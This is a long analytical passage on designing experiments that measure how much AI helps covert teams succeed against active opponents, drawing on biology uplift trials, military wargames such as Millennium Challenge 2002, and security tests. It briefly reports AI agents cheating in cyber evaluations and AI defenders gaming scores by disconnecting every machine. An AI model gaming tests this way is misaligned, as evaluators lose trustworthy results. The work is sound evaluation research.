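| 96% | 20 | 44% | 97% |
| 61% | 5 | 8% | 44% |

Packing car parts allows retries because a dropped part can go back in the bin. Many other physical tasks don't allow retries because a mistake destroys the material or attracts attention. Reliability in a factory also depends heavily on the parts and lighting staying the same and on nobody trying to interfere.

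These results weaken the claim that AI cannot do physical work, but so far only for repetitive work in prepared places. They matter more for large organizations that could seize power than for small groups of outsiders, because a government or a big company can buy, house and repair robots. For such an organization, the question of consent raised by Davidson and colleagues becomes more pressing, because a robot guard replaces a person who might refuse. Neither robot test resembles guarding a building closely enough to show when robots will be able to do it.

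Robots also complicate the definition of uplift. If only the AI group has them, the experiment measures the combined effect of AI and robots. If both groups have them, the control group needs a way to operate them without AI. The experimenter has to decide which comparison matches the target operation and state that choice.

### Learning, and the length of the test

The Active Site trial, the longest of the uplift experiments described so far, gave each participant 156 hours, about a month of full-time work. Five people working full-time for a year would together put in about 10,000 hours.

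The length of a test can decide its result. Suppose teams with AI finish a project in 10 weeks and teams without it finish in 16. A 12-week trial would show an uplift of 100 percentage points in the success rate, while a 20-week trial would show none. Experimenters should therefore report how long teams took to succeed as well as how many succeeded.

How much saved time matters depends on the opposition. The AI group in the Active Site trial grew cells successfully about six days sooner. At the illustrative discovery risk of 0.5% per person per month from the headcount calculation, working six fewer days lowers a five-person group's chance of discovery by only about half a percentage point. If police already have a suspect, six days could decide whether the group finishes before it is caught.

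People also learn during a test, so the control group may catch up. At Los Alamos, three of the five people with AI and one of the five without it succeeded on their first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. But the paper also states that only one more person in the control group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make that group's total two and leave the gap at two people. Experts had advised people who got stuck, which may have helped the control group more.

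Users' opinions of AI can also change during a trial. Between the second and eighth weeks at Active Site, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The AI may have been most useful for getting started. Users may also have been learning when not to trust it, in which case they would make better use of it in a longer operation.

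### Models that change during the work

Participants in the Active Site trial received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the study ended, so its results for AI reflect a mixture of models. A team running a year-long operation would use several generations of models and keep adjusting its methods to them.

Trials can't keep up with the release of new models. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and by Righetti's count four new frontier models appeared while it was running. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that developers run on every model. This seems sensible where a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, but it works less well for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them.

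After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster in the study by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The later finding that 2026 models avoid some of the decisive errors suggests that these predictions may already be too low.

A team can also lose its model if the provider closes its account or retires a version that the team has built its work around. Suppose AI gives an uplift of 30 percentage points to teams that still have it at the end of a year, when they need it most, and 5% of the teams that still have access lose it each month. Only 54% would still have it by then. If the others do as well as teams that never had AI, the average uplift falls to about 16 points. If they have neglected to learn skills that the AI supplied, it falls further. An experimenter could measure the effect of losing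 access by withdrawing AI from randomly chosen teams partway through and comparing them with teams that worked without it from the start.

### Opponents who change tactics

Defenders also learn, and a small set of computer simulations gives early evidence on what happens when they change approach during an attack. Seven automated attackers, ranging from one that acted at random to an elaborate design that used GPT-4o-mini to choose goals, each faced four kinds of defence 30 times on a simulated company network of 13 machines. One defence switched at the twentieth step from reacting to intrusions to acting in advance. The elaborate attacker, which looked for signs that defenders had undone its work and then chose a new goal, succeeded in 56.7% of its runs, while attackers that could not adapt never succeeded.

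The switch may not explain this contrast. The attackers that could not adapt also scored 0% when the defence acted in advance from the beginning, so that defence could have beaten them without a surprise switch. The elaborate attacker succeeded in 100% of runs against the reactive defence, 50% against the one that acted in advance, and 56.7% against the switching defence, which is between the two. The defenders also switched at a fixed step whatever the attacker did, whereas a human opponent would respond to what they saw.

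With 30 runs, the 56.7% rate is compatible with a true rate of about 37% to 75%. A version of the same attacker with a memory of earlier runs did worse against the switching defence, at 36.7%, although chance could explain the difference. All the runs used one simulated network and a small, old model, with no human participants. The results support testing AI against opponents who change tactics, but they can't be used to estimate uplift.

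Opponents can also slow an operation without finding it. Ouagrham-Gormley notes that the prospect of an inspection or police activity has led covert weapons programmes to pause work or move their equipment. A test that counts only detections would miss such setbacks, which could raise or lower uplift, as in the earlier bottleneck example.

### When one person leaves

When one member of a five-person team leaves, the team loses a fifth of its labour and often the only person who knows how to do some part of the work. Departures are likely over a long operation. If each member has a 2% chance of leaving each month, the team has a 70% chance of losing at least one person within a year. At the same rate, a department of 100 would lose about two people a month, but it can usually cover for them.

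In the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions within eight weeks. If members of five-person teams did so independently at the same rate, about 59% of teams would lose at least one member in that time. Volunteers can leave a laboratory much more easily than conspirators can leave a plot, so the figure is probably too high for a covert group. But covert groups also lose members to arrest, illness and fear, and replacing them means telling someone new about the plot.

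The way researchers count dropouts affects the uplift they report. Hong and colleagues' main analysis counts the 25 dropouts as failures, giving success rates of 69% and 55% for growing cells. Excluding them raises the rates to 80% and 63%, and the difference becomes statistically significant (P = 0.025). Counting dropouts as failures is the better guide for an operation, because a person who has left contributes nothing. Neither method measures how a departure harms the rest of a team, since each participant in the trial worked alone.

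AI might help a team cope with losing a member. Records of the team's exchanges with a model could help the others take over the missing member's work, and the model can do some of that work itself. But Ouagrham-Gormley argues that communal knowledge, which by definition nobody has written down, tends to disappear when a team separates. A group in hiding also tries not to keep detailed records. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by removing a randomly chosen member from half of the teams midway through a test and comparing how well teams with and without AI recover.

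## What earlier exercises with opponents show

None of the AI experiments described so far combines teams of people, an active opponent and a control group. Governments have long run exercises that pit people against live opponents, as well as experiments on what a small team can achieve. These did not involve AI, so they can't measure AI uplift, but they show how a result can depend on which conditions are made realistic.

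### Small teams that nobody tried to stop

In 1964, the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a weapon using only published sources, to find out whether a country with limited resources could do the same. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two left the next year. The project, called the Nth Country Experiment, was planned for one year and took about three (National Security Archive, 2025). After the team's final briefing, a Livermore weapons designer told them that their device would have exploded with a force on the order of the Hiroshima bomb's. According to the Nuclear Museum, some experts doubt that the team succeeded so fully. Two reviewers wrote a critique at the time, but officials have withheld so much of it that outsiders can't weigh the objections.

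The organizers barred the physicists from using classified material. The physicists could also communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have told them that they were on the right track. An uplift experiment runs the same risk when staff who know the answer help participants, as the experts did at Los Alamos.

Almost everything else about the setting was easy. Nobody was looking for the team, and it only had to design a weapon, not build it or obtain the material. The project's report assumed that production would need plants with several hundred staff. If production took 300 people a year (an invented figure in that range), the roughly three person-years of design would be about 1% of the labour, and an AI that did the design instantly would save almost no labour. But the design took three years, so a country that could not start production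 without it would save most of that time. The share of the work that AI speeds up therefore depends on whether one counts labour or elapsed time.

The physicists were also unusual. James Frank, who edited the report, told audiences that Livermore's selection had put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and that not just any three physicists would have succeeded. They chose the harder of two kinds of design partly because it was more interesting, and the two reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results. The three years therefore measure how long able and curious people took to solve a problem they enjoyed. AI might save people like these time but could add little to their chance of success, since they succeeded without it.

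Project BACCHUS, in the late 1990s, added real purchasing and production. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency set up a small plant like one a terrorist group might build, to find out what signs it would give off. Staff used equipment anyone could buy and made only harmless stand-ins for a weapon, according to the spokeswoman Victoria Clarke at the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001). emptywheel's *Project BACUS Facility at Dugway Has Both Fermentation and Weaponization Capabilities* (2011) quotes a later assessment that the plant had no signature that intelligence agencies could observe.

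According to GlobalSecurity's page *Nevada Test Site*, the agency put the plant in an abandoned building in a closed part of the test site for security. This kept the public safe, but it also meant there were no neighbours, landlords or local police who might notice the plant, as they might a real one. The staff also had nothing to fear from discovery. A plant that goes unnoticed is evidence of good hiding only if somebody searched hard for it, so an experiment that measures concealment has to specify the search as carefully as the hiding, including who looks, with what tools and for how long.

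### Opponents who usually win

The US Air Force began its Red Flag exercises in 1975, after studies of the Vietnam War found that pilots were most likely to be shot down in their first ten or so missions. Visiting crews fly the equivalent of those missions over the Nevada desert against experienced pilots who imitate an enemy's tactics. A few years later, the Army opened its National Training Center in California, where a resident opposing force fights one visiting unit after another. Lasers on the weapons record hits, and observers then review with the visiting unit what went wrong.

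Both exercises have opponents who think for themselves, but neither includes surprise, since the visitors know when and where they will fight. The Army's resident force also knows the ground better than most real enemies would. Visiting units usually lose to it, which suits their training.

That imbalance would make AI's effect harder to detect in an experiment. Suppose AI raises a team's chance of success from 30% to 60% against an ordinary opponent, but only from 2% to 6% against an excellent one. A researcher would need about 40 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the first difference, and about 370 to detect the second. The resident force also improves with practice, so organizers would have to mix teams with and without AI throughout the schedule.

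### Millennium Challenge 2002

Scheduling problems can take away an opponent's freedom halfway through a test. A well-documented example is Millennium Challenge 2002, which the US Joint Forces Command held from 24 July to 15 August that year to assess new concepts for winning wars quickly. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reports that the exercise combined computer simulation with 13,500 real troops and cost $250 million. In a scenario set in 2007, a Blue team of 350 people played American forces, and a Red team of 90, led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played a hostile commander in the Persian Gulf region.

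In a scripted exercise in 2001, controllers told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles. Blue had never located them, but the controllers assumed that future sensors would. Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the exercise had supported its concepts. When Van Riper complained, the command promised him free play in 2002, and its head, General Buck Kernan, said publicly that Red could win.

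The 2002 exercise did limit information realistically. Van Riper describes this in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a report that the U.S. Department of Defense partly declassified in 2024. Technicians cut his computer off from Blue's data, and he followed events through a simulated news channel and his own commanders. He hid his plans from the person playing his country's supreme leader and correctly suspected that the leader was hiding intentions from him too.

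Van Riper expected an attack and struck first. In the simulation, missiles and small boats sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, within about ten minutes. Controllers ruled that only four ships had been destroyed, none of them a major warship. Van Riper wrote that the controllers had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue. Kernan had the fleet refloated, and the controllers tightened the rules further.

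| Restriction on Red | Controllers' reason | Damage to the assessment, in Van Riper's view |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks at night unless Blue acted first | Too few staff to run Blue around the clock | Significant |
| No shooting down of a transport aircraft by terrorists | The computer handling Blue's deployment could not stop or change its run | Moderate to significant |
| Surrender on two of four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four | Moderate |
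| No chemical weapons | Out of character for the Red commander; later, Blue's reply would have been too highly classified | Significant |
| Controllers direct Red's forces from 29 July | Live troops were due to land, and Blue had not cleared the way | Very significant |

Several of these reasons involve shortages of staff, computers or time. Organizers can end up scripting an exercise even if they don't favor a side, because each shortage makes one more enemy move inconvenient. Van Riper stepped down as commander after six days.

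Kernan gave the official defence at a briefing, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He mainly argued that Millennium Challenge was an experiment on concepts, such as whether a headquarters could plan a raid at short notice, and he didn't much mind which side won. He also had large transport aircraft for only 36 hours, because forces were needed for real operations. In the exercise, Blue could not wait for contaminated ground to clear or land somewhere else, as it would have done in a war.

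His third argument is that the virtual fleet was sunk while it sat within sight of the enemy instead of over the horizon, because the simulation copied the positions of live ships that had to stay in training lanes close to the coast. The organizers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic. Van Riper's report covers one related fault, which kept Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When an expert removed all the hits from such missiles, Blue lost only one ship fewer. That check didn't correct the ships' positions, though, so nobody can say how the fleet would have done at its normal distance.

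The defence justifies the restart better than it justifies the conclusions. Refloating the virtual fleet was a reasonable way to save the rest of the exercise, because thousands of troops were waiting. But the enemy then had orders not to stop the landing, so Blue's success is no evidence that the concepts would work against an enemy who tried to stop it. Although Kernan denied that the command had fixed the result in advance, its own final report conceded that controllers had limited Red "to the point where the end state was scripted". The U.S. Joint Forces Command summary of that report still calls the exercise its most extensive and realistic assessment to date.

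Blue's commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, called the early defeat a disaster that taught everyone a lesson, and he later set up at least 20 opposing teams of his own. After the restart, Blue changed its approach and fended off further attacks. The two phases are hard to compare because in the second one Blue was more experienced and Red was less free.

Restarts would be more damaging in an uplift experiment, because they help the group that is defeated more often. Suppose an early attack knocks out 60% of the teams without AI and 30% of the teams with it, and half of the survivors in each group go on to succeed. The success rates are then 20% and 35%, an uplift of 15 points. If the researchers put every defeated team back in play and tell the opponent not to repeat the attack, half of each group succeeds and the uplift disappears. Kernan said he preferred to test concepts in simulation,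 where one can stop, reset and repeat. Researchers can do this too, provided they keep each defeat in the results.

The opponent's incentives can also affect the result. Van Riper already distrusted the concepts, and Zenko argues that he set out to expose their faults by winning. Kernan had picked him for being devious, which made the test demanding. But an opposing team that wants a technology to fail may concentrate its effort on the teams that use it, and the measured uplift would then partly reflect the opponents' opinion of the technology. Keeping the opposing team from knowing which teams have AI would reduce this risk.

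The controllers' model assumed that once Blue had destroyed Red's main communications, Red would switch to channels that Blue could intercept. Red had prepared a plan to avoid this, which the controllers accepted only after detailed briefings. Models tend to reflect their builders' habits, so an opponent who does something else looks like an error in the game. Experimenters could likewise mistake an AI-assisted team's approach for an error if they had never considered it.

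### Defenders who know that a test is coming

Kernan also complained that Van Riper knew exactly when Blue would have to act, because the live troops followed a timetable. In security tests, the defenders usually have the advantage of advance notice.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns commercial nuclear plants before staging mock attacks on them, because the guards carry loaded weapons and could kill someone in an unannounced attack, and because a second shift has to protect the plant during the exercise. But in 2003 Congress's auditors criticized the programme because plants had added guards or barriers for the exercises, and because the mock attackers lacked training in terrorist tactics and used unrealistic weapons. A year later, the Department of Energy's inspector general reported a worse case at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, where guards had seen computer simulations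 of the mock attacks before the test and then did better than the simulations had predicted.

Unannounced tests have produced much worse results for defenders. In 2009, Congress's auditors reported that their investigators carried bomb components past the guards at all ten of the high-security federal buildings they tried. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got banned items through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. That is a miss rate of 96%, and the true rate is likely between 88% and 99%.

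The airport tests and the plant exercises differ in too many other ways for the contrast in their results to measure the effect of advance notice. An armed assault is obvious once it starts, whereas in a checkpoint test somebody has to spot one item in a bag. The airport testers probably also knew the screening's weak points better than most smugglers would. To isolate the effect of notice, organizers would have to run the same test at similar sites and choose at random which ones to warn.

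Advance notice of an exercise lets managers put extra people on duty, and it also changes how guards interpret odd events. Suppose an alarm is 20 times as likely during an attack as at other times. If a guard thinks that only one shift in 10,000 includes an attack, the alarm raises the probability of one to about 0.2%, and it is sensible to assume a fault. If an exercise is due and the guard puts the chance of an attack at one half, the same alarm raises it to 95%. Warned defenders therefore respond faster even if they are no more skilled or diligent.

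Warning the defenders can greatly change the measured uplift. If screeners miss 96% of banned items on an ordinary day, AI can add at most 4 percentage points to a smuggler's chance of getting through. If warned screeners stop 80% of items, AI can add up to 80 points. An announced test could therefore find that AI greatly helps people evade a defence that they already evade without it on most days. The warned result becomes relevant once an attempt has failed and the defenders know that someone is trying, so analysts need both figures for a long operation.

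Cyber ranges with AI defenders have the same flaw, since the defenders were there only to stop an intruder.

### Locked Shields

A NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia has run Locked Shields every year since 2010. It is the largest international exercise in which people defend computer networks against live attackers. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella et al., 2025) describes its format. For two days, each defending team looks after more than 140 real and virtual machines that belong to an invented country, including industrial control systems and mobile network equipment. The defenders secure the machines before the attacks start, then detect intrusions, write reports, restore damaged systems and answer requests from users.

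The attackers are people, the systems are varied, and the defenders have ordinary work to do while under attack. But the defenders are specialist teams who know the date and have time to prepare. Two days is also too short for an attacker to lie low or for a defender to grow careless.

The scoring is worth copying because teams earn points for keeping services available as well as for resisting attacks, so they can't win by cutting every machine off, as the AI defenders on the 30-machine range did. Many teams also defend the same kind of network, which provides the repetition that Millennium Challenge lacked. Organizers could give AI to randomly chosen defending teams and compare their scores with the others'.

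This would measure uplift for defenders. Measuring it for attackers would require many attacking teams, which is harder to arrange in an exercise with a single red team. Fair scoring also conflicts with free play. If every defending team has to face the same attacks, the attackers can't follow up an unusual weakness they find in one team's network. The organizers of an uplift experiment would have to decide how much to restrict the attackers so that teams can be compared.

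Dijk and colleagues published labelled data from the rehearsal before the 2024 exercise, with more than 6 million log entries. Outsiders can use such data, instead of relying on the score, to check what the attackers did and when traces of it appeared.

### Whether games predict real behaviour

Researchers on war disagree more about what kind of evidence games provide than about whether games are useful. In a 2018 article in *Science*, Reddie and colleagues argued that traditional wargames produce too little data, because each involves few players and organizers rarely repeat one under the same conditions. They proposed online games with many players and experimental controls. In a 2022 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider describe games as a way to study decisions that are rare or secret in real life. They note that a game with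 senior officials and a detailed scenario resembles a real crisis more closely than a simple game with hundreds of volunteers, but is harder to repeat and control.

Under both proposals, players still know they are in a game. An experienced general has habits that a volunteer lacks, but neither will lose a war or go to prison because of how they play. Repeating a game thousands of times gives a more precise estimate, but only of how people behave in games, so researchers still need to check the results against real events.

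The known matches between exercises and later events are mostly anecdotes. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, an umpire in a Japanese rehearsal reportedly reversed a ruling that American bombers had sunk Japanese aircraft carriers, and Japan then lost four carriers in the battle. The story comes from the memoir of the airman Mitsuo Fuchida, parts of which historians have since discredited. People also remember this rehearsal because of what happened next, and have forgotten hundreds of games that predicted nothing.

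Millennium Challenge has a similar reputation. The National Security Archive (2024) quotes a *Washington Post* records specialist who thinks Van Riper's report foreshadowed the challenges American forces would meet in Iraq. But in the 2003 invasion, Iraq sank no American warship and its regular army collapsed within weeks, which is closer to the exercise's scripted ending than to its free-play phase. The long fight against irregular forces afterwards fits Van Riper's warnings better. Either phase can look prophetic depending on which events one picks, so a fair check requires organizers to write down their predictions before the operation.

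Pauly's own work on Cold War games has the opposite weakness. He found that the American officials who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and no government has used one in war since 1945. The games match history, but so would a forecast that nobody would ever use nuclear weapons, so the match is weak evidence of how well games predict less obvious choices.

If exercises correctly predicted the winner of the later operation 70% of the time, a systematic test would need about 37 independent pairs of exercise and operation to have an 80% chance of distinguishing their record from chance. There are far fewer famous cases than that, and people chose them for their outcomes.

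The best evidence that realistic opponents matter comes from air combat over Vietnam, where the US Air Force served as a rough control group for the Navy. Until 1968, each service shot down a little over two enemy aircraft for every one it lost in air combat. The Navy then opened the school known as Top Gun, where pilots practised against instructors who flew like the enemy. When the air war resumed, the Navy's ratio rose to about 12 to 1, while the Air Force's stayed near 2 to 1. Some of the gap may be due to chance or circumstance, because the Navy's later ratio is based on very few losses and the two services didn't fly identical missions.

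The comparison shows an effect of training but doesn't test whether exercise scores predict combat results. It does suggest that a team's first encounter with a live opponent is a poor guide to how it performs after practice. An uplift experiment with a single encounter would therefore understate the uplift if people with AI learn faster from a defeat, and overstate it if the control group catches up with practice.

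## Designing an uplift experiment with an opposing team

A test of whether uplift holds under opposition needs a control group, as in an uplift experiment, and live opponents, as in a military or security exercise. Designing one takes seven steps, and the choices at each step can change the result. For example, teams of five could have a week to prepare a surprise product launch in an invented market while an opposing team tries to find out the date and place and stop the launch. The task is harmless but involves planning, purchases, secrecy and people on site.

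### Step 1: Form four groups

Researchers randomly give AI to half of the operating teams, then randomly assign half of each group to face an opposing team. The usual design has only the two unopposed groups, so it can't show whether uplift persists under opposition. Using only the two opposed groups would show the uplift under opposition, but not how much opposition changed it. With all four groups, researchers can calculate both uplifts and compare them. The result can depend on whether they measure uplift as a difference or a ratio, so they should register that choice before the first run.

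The closest precedent is the experiment described in *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues), which tested decoys, fake computers that defenders put on a network to mislead intruders. The experiment independently varied whether a simulated company network contained decoys and whether the people attacking it were told that it might. The 139 participants, professionals who break into networks to find weaknesses, each attacked an identical copy of the network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports that behaviour changed most when decoys were present and the attackers knew it, which a study that varied only one of the two factors would have missed.

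Neither factor in the study was AI, and decoys don't react to an intruder as an opposing team would. But the study shows what can go wrong. The researchers had to drop 16 participants, ten of them because one session started late. They also put everyone in a session in the same group where they could. This keeps participants from learning that others have different conditions, but anything unusual about a session then affects one group more than the rest. Uplift researchers can mix groups within each session if teams work in separate rooms.

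The main risk at this step is that control teams secretly use AI. In an experiment where teams would succeed 30% of the time without AI and 60% with it, the true uplift is 30 points. If a fifth of the control teams used AI and did as well as the AI group, the control success rate would rise to 36% and the measured uplift would fall to 24 points. Researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested lending participants restricted laptops and offering an amnesty afterwards to anyone who admits to cheating. Dropping the teams that cheated from the analysis creates a new problem, because those teams are probably either struggling or unusually ambitious. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping every team in its assigned group for the main analysis and estimating the effect of actual use separately.

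### Step 2: Choose the opponents and what they know

Retired investigators and corporate security staff make inventive opponents, but they are scarce and expensive. Students are easier to recruit but also easier to beat. AI agents don't tire and can oppose every operating team with the same skill. Researchers should choose opponents to suit the target operation, but avoid an opposing team that would always win or always lose, because it would provide almost no information about uplift. They can run a small pilot to check that the opponents stop some teams but not all of them.

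If the whole experiment used one opposing team, the result would depend on that team's habits. Using several opposing teams avoids this, provided each faces equal numbers of operating teams with and without AI, so that a strong opponent lowers both groups' results alike. With 124 opposed operating teams, for example, 31 opposing teams could each face two that have AI and two that don't.

Researchers must also decide whether the opponents have AI. If the target operation would face a police force that hardly uses AI, an opposing team with the newest model would be too strong. If the forecast is for several years ahead, an opposing team without AI would probably be too weak. Testing opponents both with and without AI takes six groups instead of four, because each of the two groups that face opponents must be split in two. Giving all opponents the model that real defenders currently use would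 keep the experiment to four groups.

An AI opponent that performs well against AI agents should also face some human teams before the experiment starts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues instructed their AI attackers to be stealthy, but the attackers did not do so, and the researchers therefore think their tests overestimate how well AI defenders detect intruders. People who fear losing a bonus may hide better than those attackers did.

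The opponents shouldn't know which teams have AI. Organizers can test this by asking them to guess after each run. Over 124 runs, opponents who are only guessing should be right no more than about 59% of the time. A higher figure means something is revealing which teams have AI, perhaps their writing style or speed. Real defenders might notice the same clues, so the finding is worth reporting even if the organizers can't remove them.

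### Include runs with no operation

Opponents who know that every session contains an operation will be as alert as guards in an announced test, so some sessions should contain no operation. In the example, a team in one of these sessions could prepare an ordinary launch that it has no reason to hide, and the opponents would have to decide whether it was concealing anything.

Blank runs also let the experimenters count false alarms. Without them, an opposing team that raised the alarm in every session would look perfect, because it would catch every operating team. The opponents should lose points for each false alarm, or they will have no reason to avoid them. If they accuse innocent teams as often as guilty ones, their accusations don't distinguish the two, and the opposed groups are facing random interruptions.

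Estimating a false alarm rate of around 10% to within five percentage points takes about 140 blank runs, more than the 124 opposed runs in the example above. AI agents can play the innocent teams to keep the cost down, as long as the opponents can't tell the agents from people.

Even if half the runs were blank, operations would be far more common in the experiment than in real life. Researchers could make operations rarer for some opponents and measure how much detection falls. But if only one session in ten contained an operation, 124 opposed runs would need 1,116 blank ones. Such a test is practical only with recordings, which the section on cheaper designs covers below.

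### Step 3: Set the rules on secrecy and detection

Opposed teams and the unopposed teams they are compared with should receive the same warning that an opposing team may be watching. If only the opposed teams heard it, the experiment would mix up the effect of opponents with the effect of expecting them. The Tularosa Study separated these effects by warning one group about decoys that weren't there. An uplift experiment can do the same by adding some unopposed teams that get no warning. Comparing the warned and unwarned unopposed teams, with and without AI, directly estimates how much performance teams give up to stay hidden.

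The simplest response to detection is to end the run, which suits an operation that fails as soon as anyone hears of it. But this treats every suspicion as fatal, while real defenders often wait for better evidence or do nothing. The experiment can instead let opponents act on what they know, for instance by cancelling the team's venue or questioning a member. They should have a small budget for such actions, so that they can't disrupt everything.

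The rules have failed if warned teams behave exactly like unwarned ones, because the penalty is then too small to matter. They have also failed if teams move their important conversations to places where the researchers can't record them. A detection rate close to 0% or 100% in the pilot means the organizers have made hiding too easy or too hard.

### Step 4: Schedule the same disruptions for every group

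Suppose the team's supplier cancels on day two, one member leaves on day four and a new regulation rules out the chosen site on day five. Every group should face these setbacks equally often. In a long experiment, early participants may tell later ones what to expect, so it's better to prepare several schedules of setbacks and use each one equally in all four groups. The Tularosa Study also required participants to sign an agreement not to reveal the task or the defences, even to other participants.

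A disruption can occur at a fixed time or when a team reaches a fixed stage. If teams with AI finish on day three, a resignation on day four affects only the teams without AI. That is fair if the study is measuring how the whole operation would go, since finishing early avoids trouble. But the comparison then includes the benefit of speed and doesn't show whether AI helps people recover. Triggering the resignation once a team has booked its venue would test recovery. Either way, researchers should report how many teams in each group experienced each disruption.

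Unplanned changes also need to affect all groups equally. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests while their team was still designing its study. If the opposed runs all took place after such a change, its effect would look like an effect of opposition. Researchers can ask the developer to keep the model version constant, and they can run all four groups in the same weeks in case it changes anyway.

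Organizers will also be tempted to intervene, as the controllers of Millennium Challenge did when they ran short of staff and time. Organizers should list in advance the permitted reasons for intervening, and record each intervention and the group it affected. If staff rescue many more teams in one group than in another, the measured uplift partly reflects their help.

### Step 5: Score more than success

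Experimenters should record which of five ways each run ends: the team succeeds unnoticed, succeeds although the opponents noticed, gives up, runs out of time, or loses to the opponents. Giving up needs its own category because an opponent can make a team quit by frightening it. If AI made teams more confident, fewer might give up but more might get caught, and a score that counted only successes could show no change.

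The researchers should also record when each team reached each stage. Simple hacking challenges give credit only for finding a hidden item, whereas *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains how the institute divides its tests into checkpoints to see how far an AI agent got. Checkpoints should be results, such as a confirmed venue, rather than the steps the organizers would have taken to get there. Otherwise a team that finds a quicker route will seem to have skipped most of the work.

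When scoring requires judgement, the judges shouldn't know which teams had AI; only the participants have to know. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends removing identifying details, shuffling the order and using judges with no other part in the study. Two or more judges should score the same work, and their agreement should exceed 0.70 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect. Researchers can ask the judges, as well as the opponents, to guess which teams had AI.

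Successes need checking too. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an AI succeeds by exploiting a fault in the test, that success would not carry over to the target operation unless the target has the same fault. Someone should therefore read the record of every successful run and decide whether the same route would exist outside the experiment. This includes runs by the teams without AI, who can also find loopholes.

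### Step 6: Calculate the number of teams

The required number of teams depends on the success rates that researchers expect, the risk of a false positive that they accept and the chance they want of detecting a real effect. With the conventional 5% risk and 80% chance (known as 80% power), the formula is:

teams per group = 7.85 × (sum over the groups of p × (1 − p)) / (effect)²

Here p is the expected success rate in a group, and the effect is the difference the experiment should detect. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance.

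Suppose AI raises the success rate from 30% to 60% when nobody opposes the teams. Detecting this uplift with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.30², or about 40 teams per group, where 0.45 is the sum of p(1 − p) over the two groups and p is a group's success rate. To test whether opposition changes the uplift, the sum covers all four groups and the effect is the difference between the uplifts with and without opposition. If opposition cuts both success rates to 15%, the sum is 0.705 and the effect is still 0.30, so each group needs about 62 teams. If opposition halves both rates, the sum is 0.7875 and the effect is only 0.15, so each group needs about 275 teams.

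| Question | Unopposed success, without and with AI | Opposed success, without and with AI | Teams per group | Total teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there uplift without opponents? | 30%, 60% | – | 40 | 80 |
| Is there uplift with opponents? | – | 15%, 30% | 118 | 236 |
| Does opposition reduce uplift, if it removes it? | 30%, 60% | 15%, 15% | 62 | 248 |
| Does opposition reduce uplift, if it halves it? | 30%, 60% | 15%, 30% | 275 | 1,100 |

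*Principles and Guidelines* gives a rule of thumb that testing an interaction takes about four times as many participants as testing a main effect. The rule assumes that the two effects are the same size, which is roughly true when opposition removes all the uplift. When opposition removes half of it, the interaction is half as large, which quadruples the required sample again. The total is 14 times the 80 teams of the simple experiment, rather than 16 times, because outcomes vary less when success rates are low.

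The guidelines also recommend a stricter false positive risk of 0.5% for new claims about AI. That raises the 248 teams to 420 and the 1,100 to 1,864. Researchers should also recruit spare teams. If they lost teams at the rate the Tularosa study lost participants, they would have to start with about 280 to finish with 248.

Even then, 248 teams could show that opposition reduces uplift but not that it eliminates it. With 62 teams in each opposed group and a 15% success rate in both, the estimate of uplift under opposition would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to five points would take about 390 teams in each opposed group. Readers should look at the range of uplifts that remain possible, since an uplift of 10 points could matter a great deal.

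Active Site's biology trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants. At that price, 248 teams of five would cost about $15 million and 1,100 teams about $68 million. These figures are too high because most of the trial's costs were fixed, as Luca Righetti points out in the METR post. Recruiting people would still be hard. The 1,100 teams would require 5,500 people, but only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants, and the largest had nearly 5,000.

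The length of the runs matters as much as the number of teams. The biology trial offered its participants about 24,000 hours in total. If 248 teams of five worked for one eight-hour day, they would use about 10,000 hours, but a day leaves little time for deliveries to fail or for anyone to get discouraged. Eight weeks on the trial's schedule would take the same teams about 193,000 hours, so a large, long experiment with live opponents is probably beyond any current budget for uplift research.

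### Cheaper designs

Researchers can save teams by getting more information from each one. The table applies the same formula to three alternatives.

| Design | Teams needed if opposition removes the uplift | Teams needed if opposition halves it |
|---|---|---|
| Four groups, scored pass or fail | 248 | 1,100 |
| Four groups, stage scores | 208 | 1,780 |
| Two rounds per team, one with opponents | 88 | 388 |
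| Opponents judge recordings | 66 | 236 |

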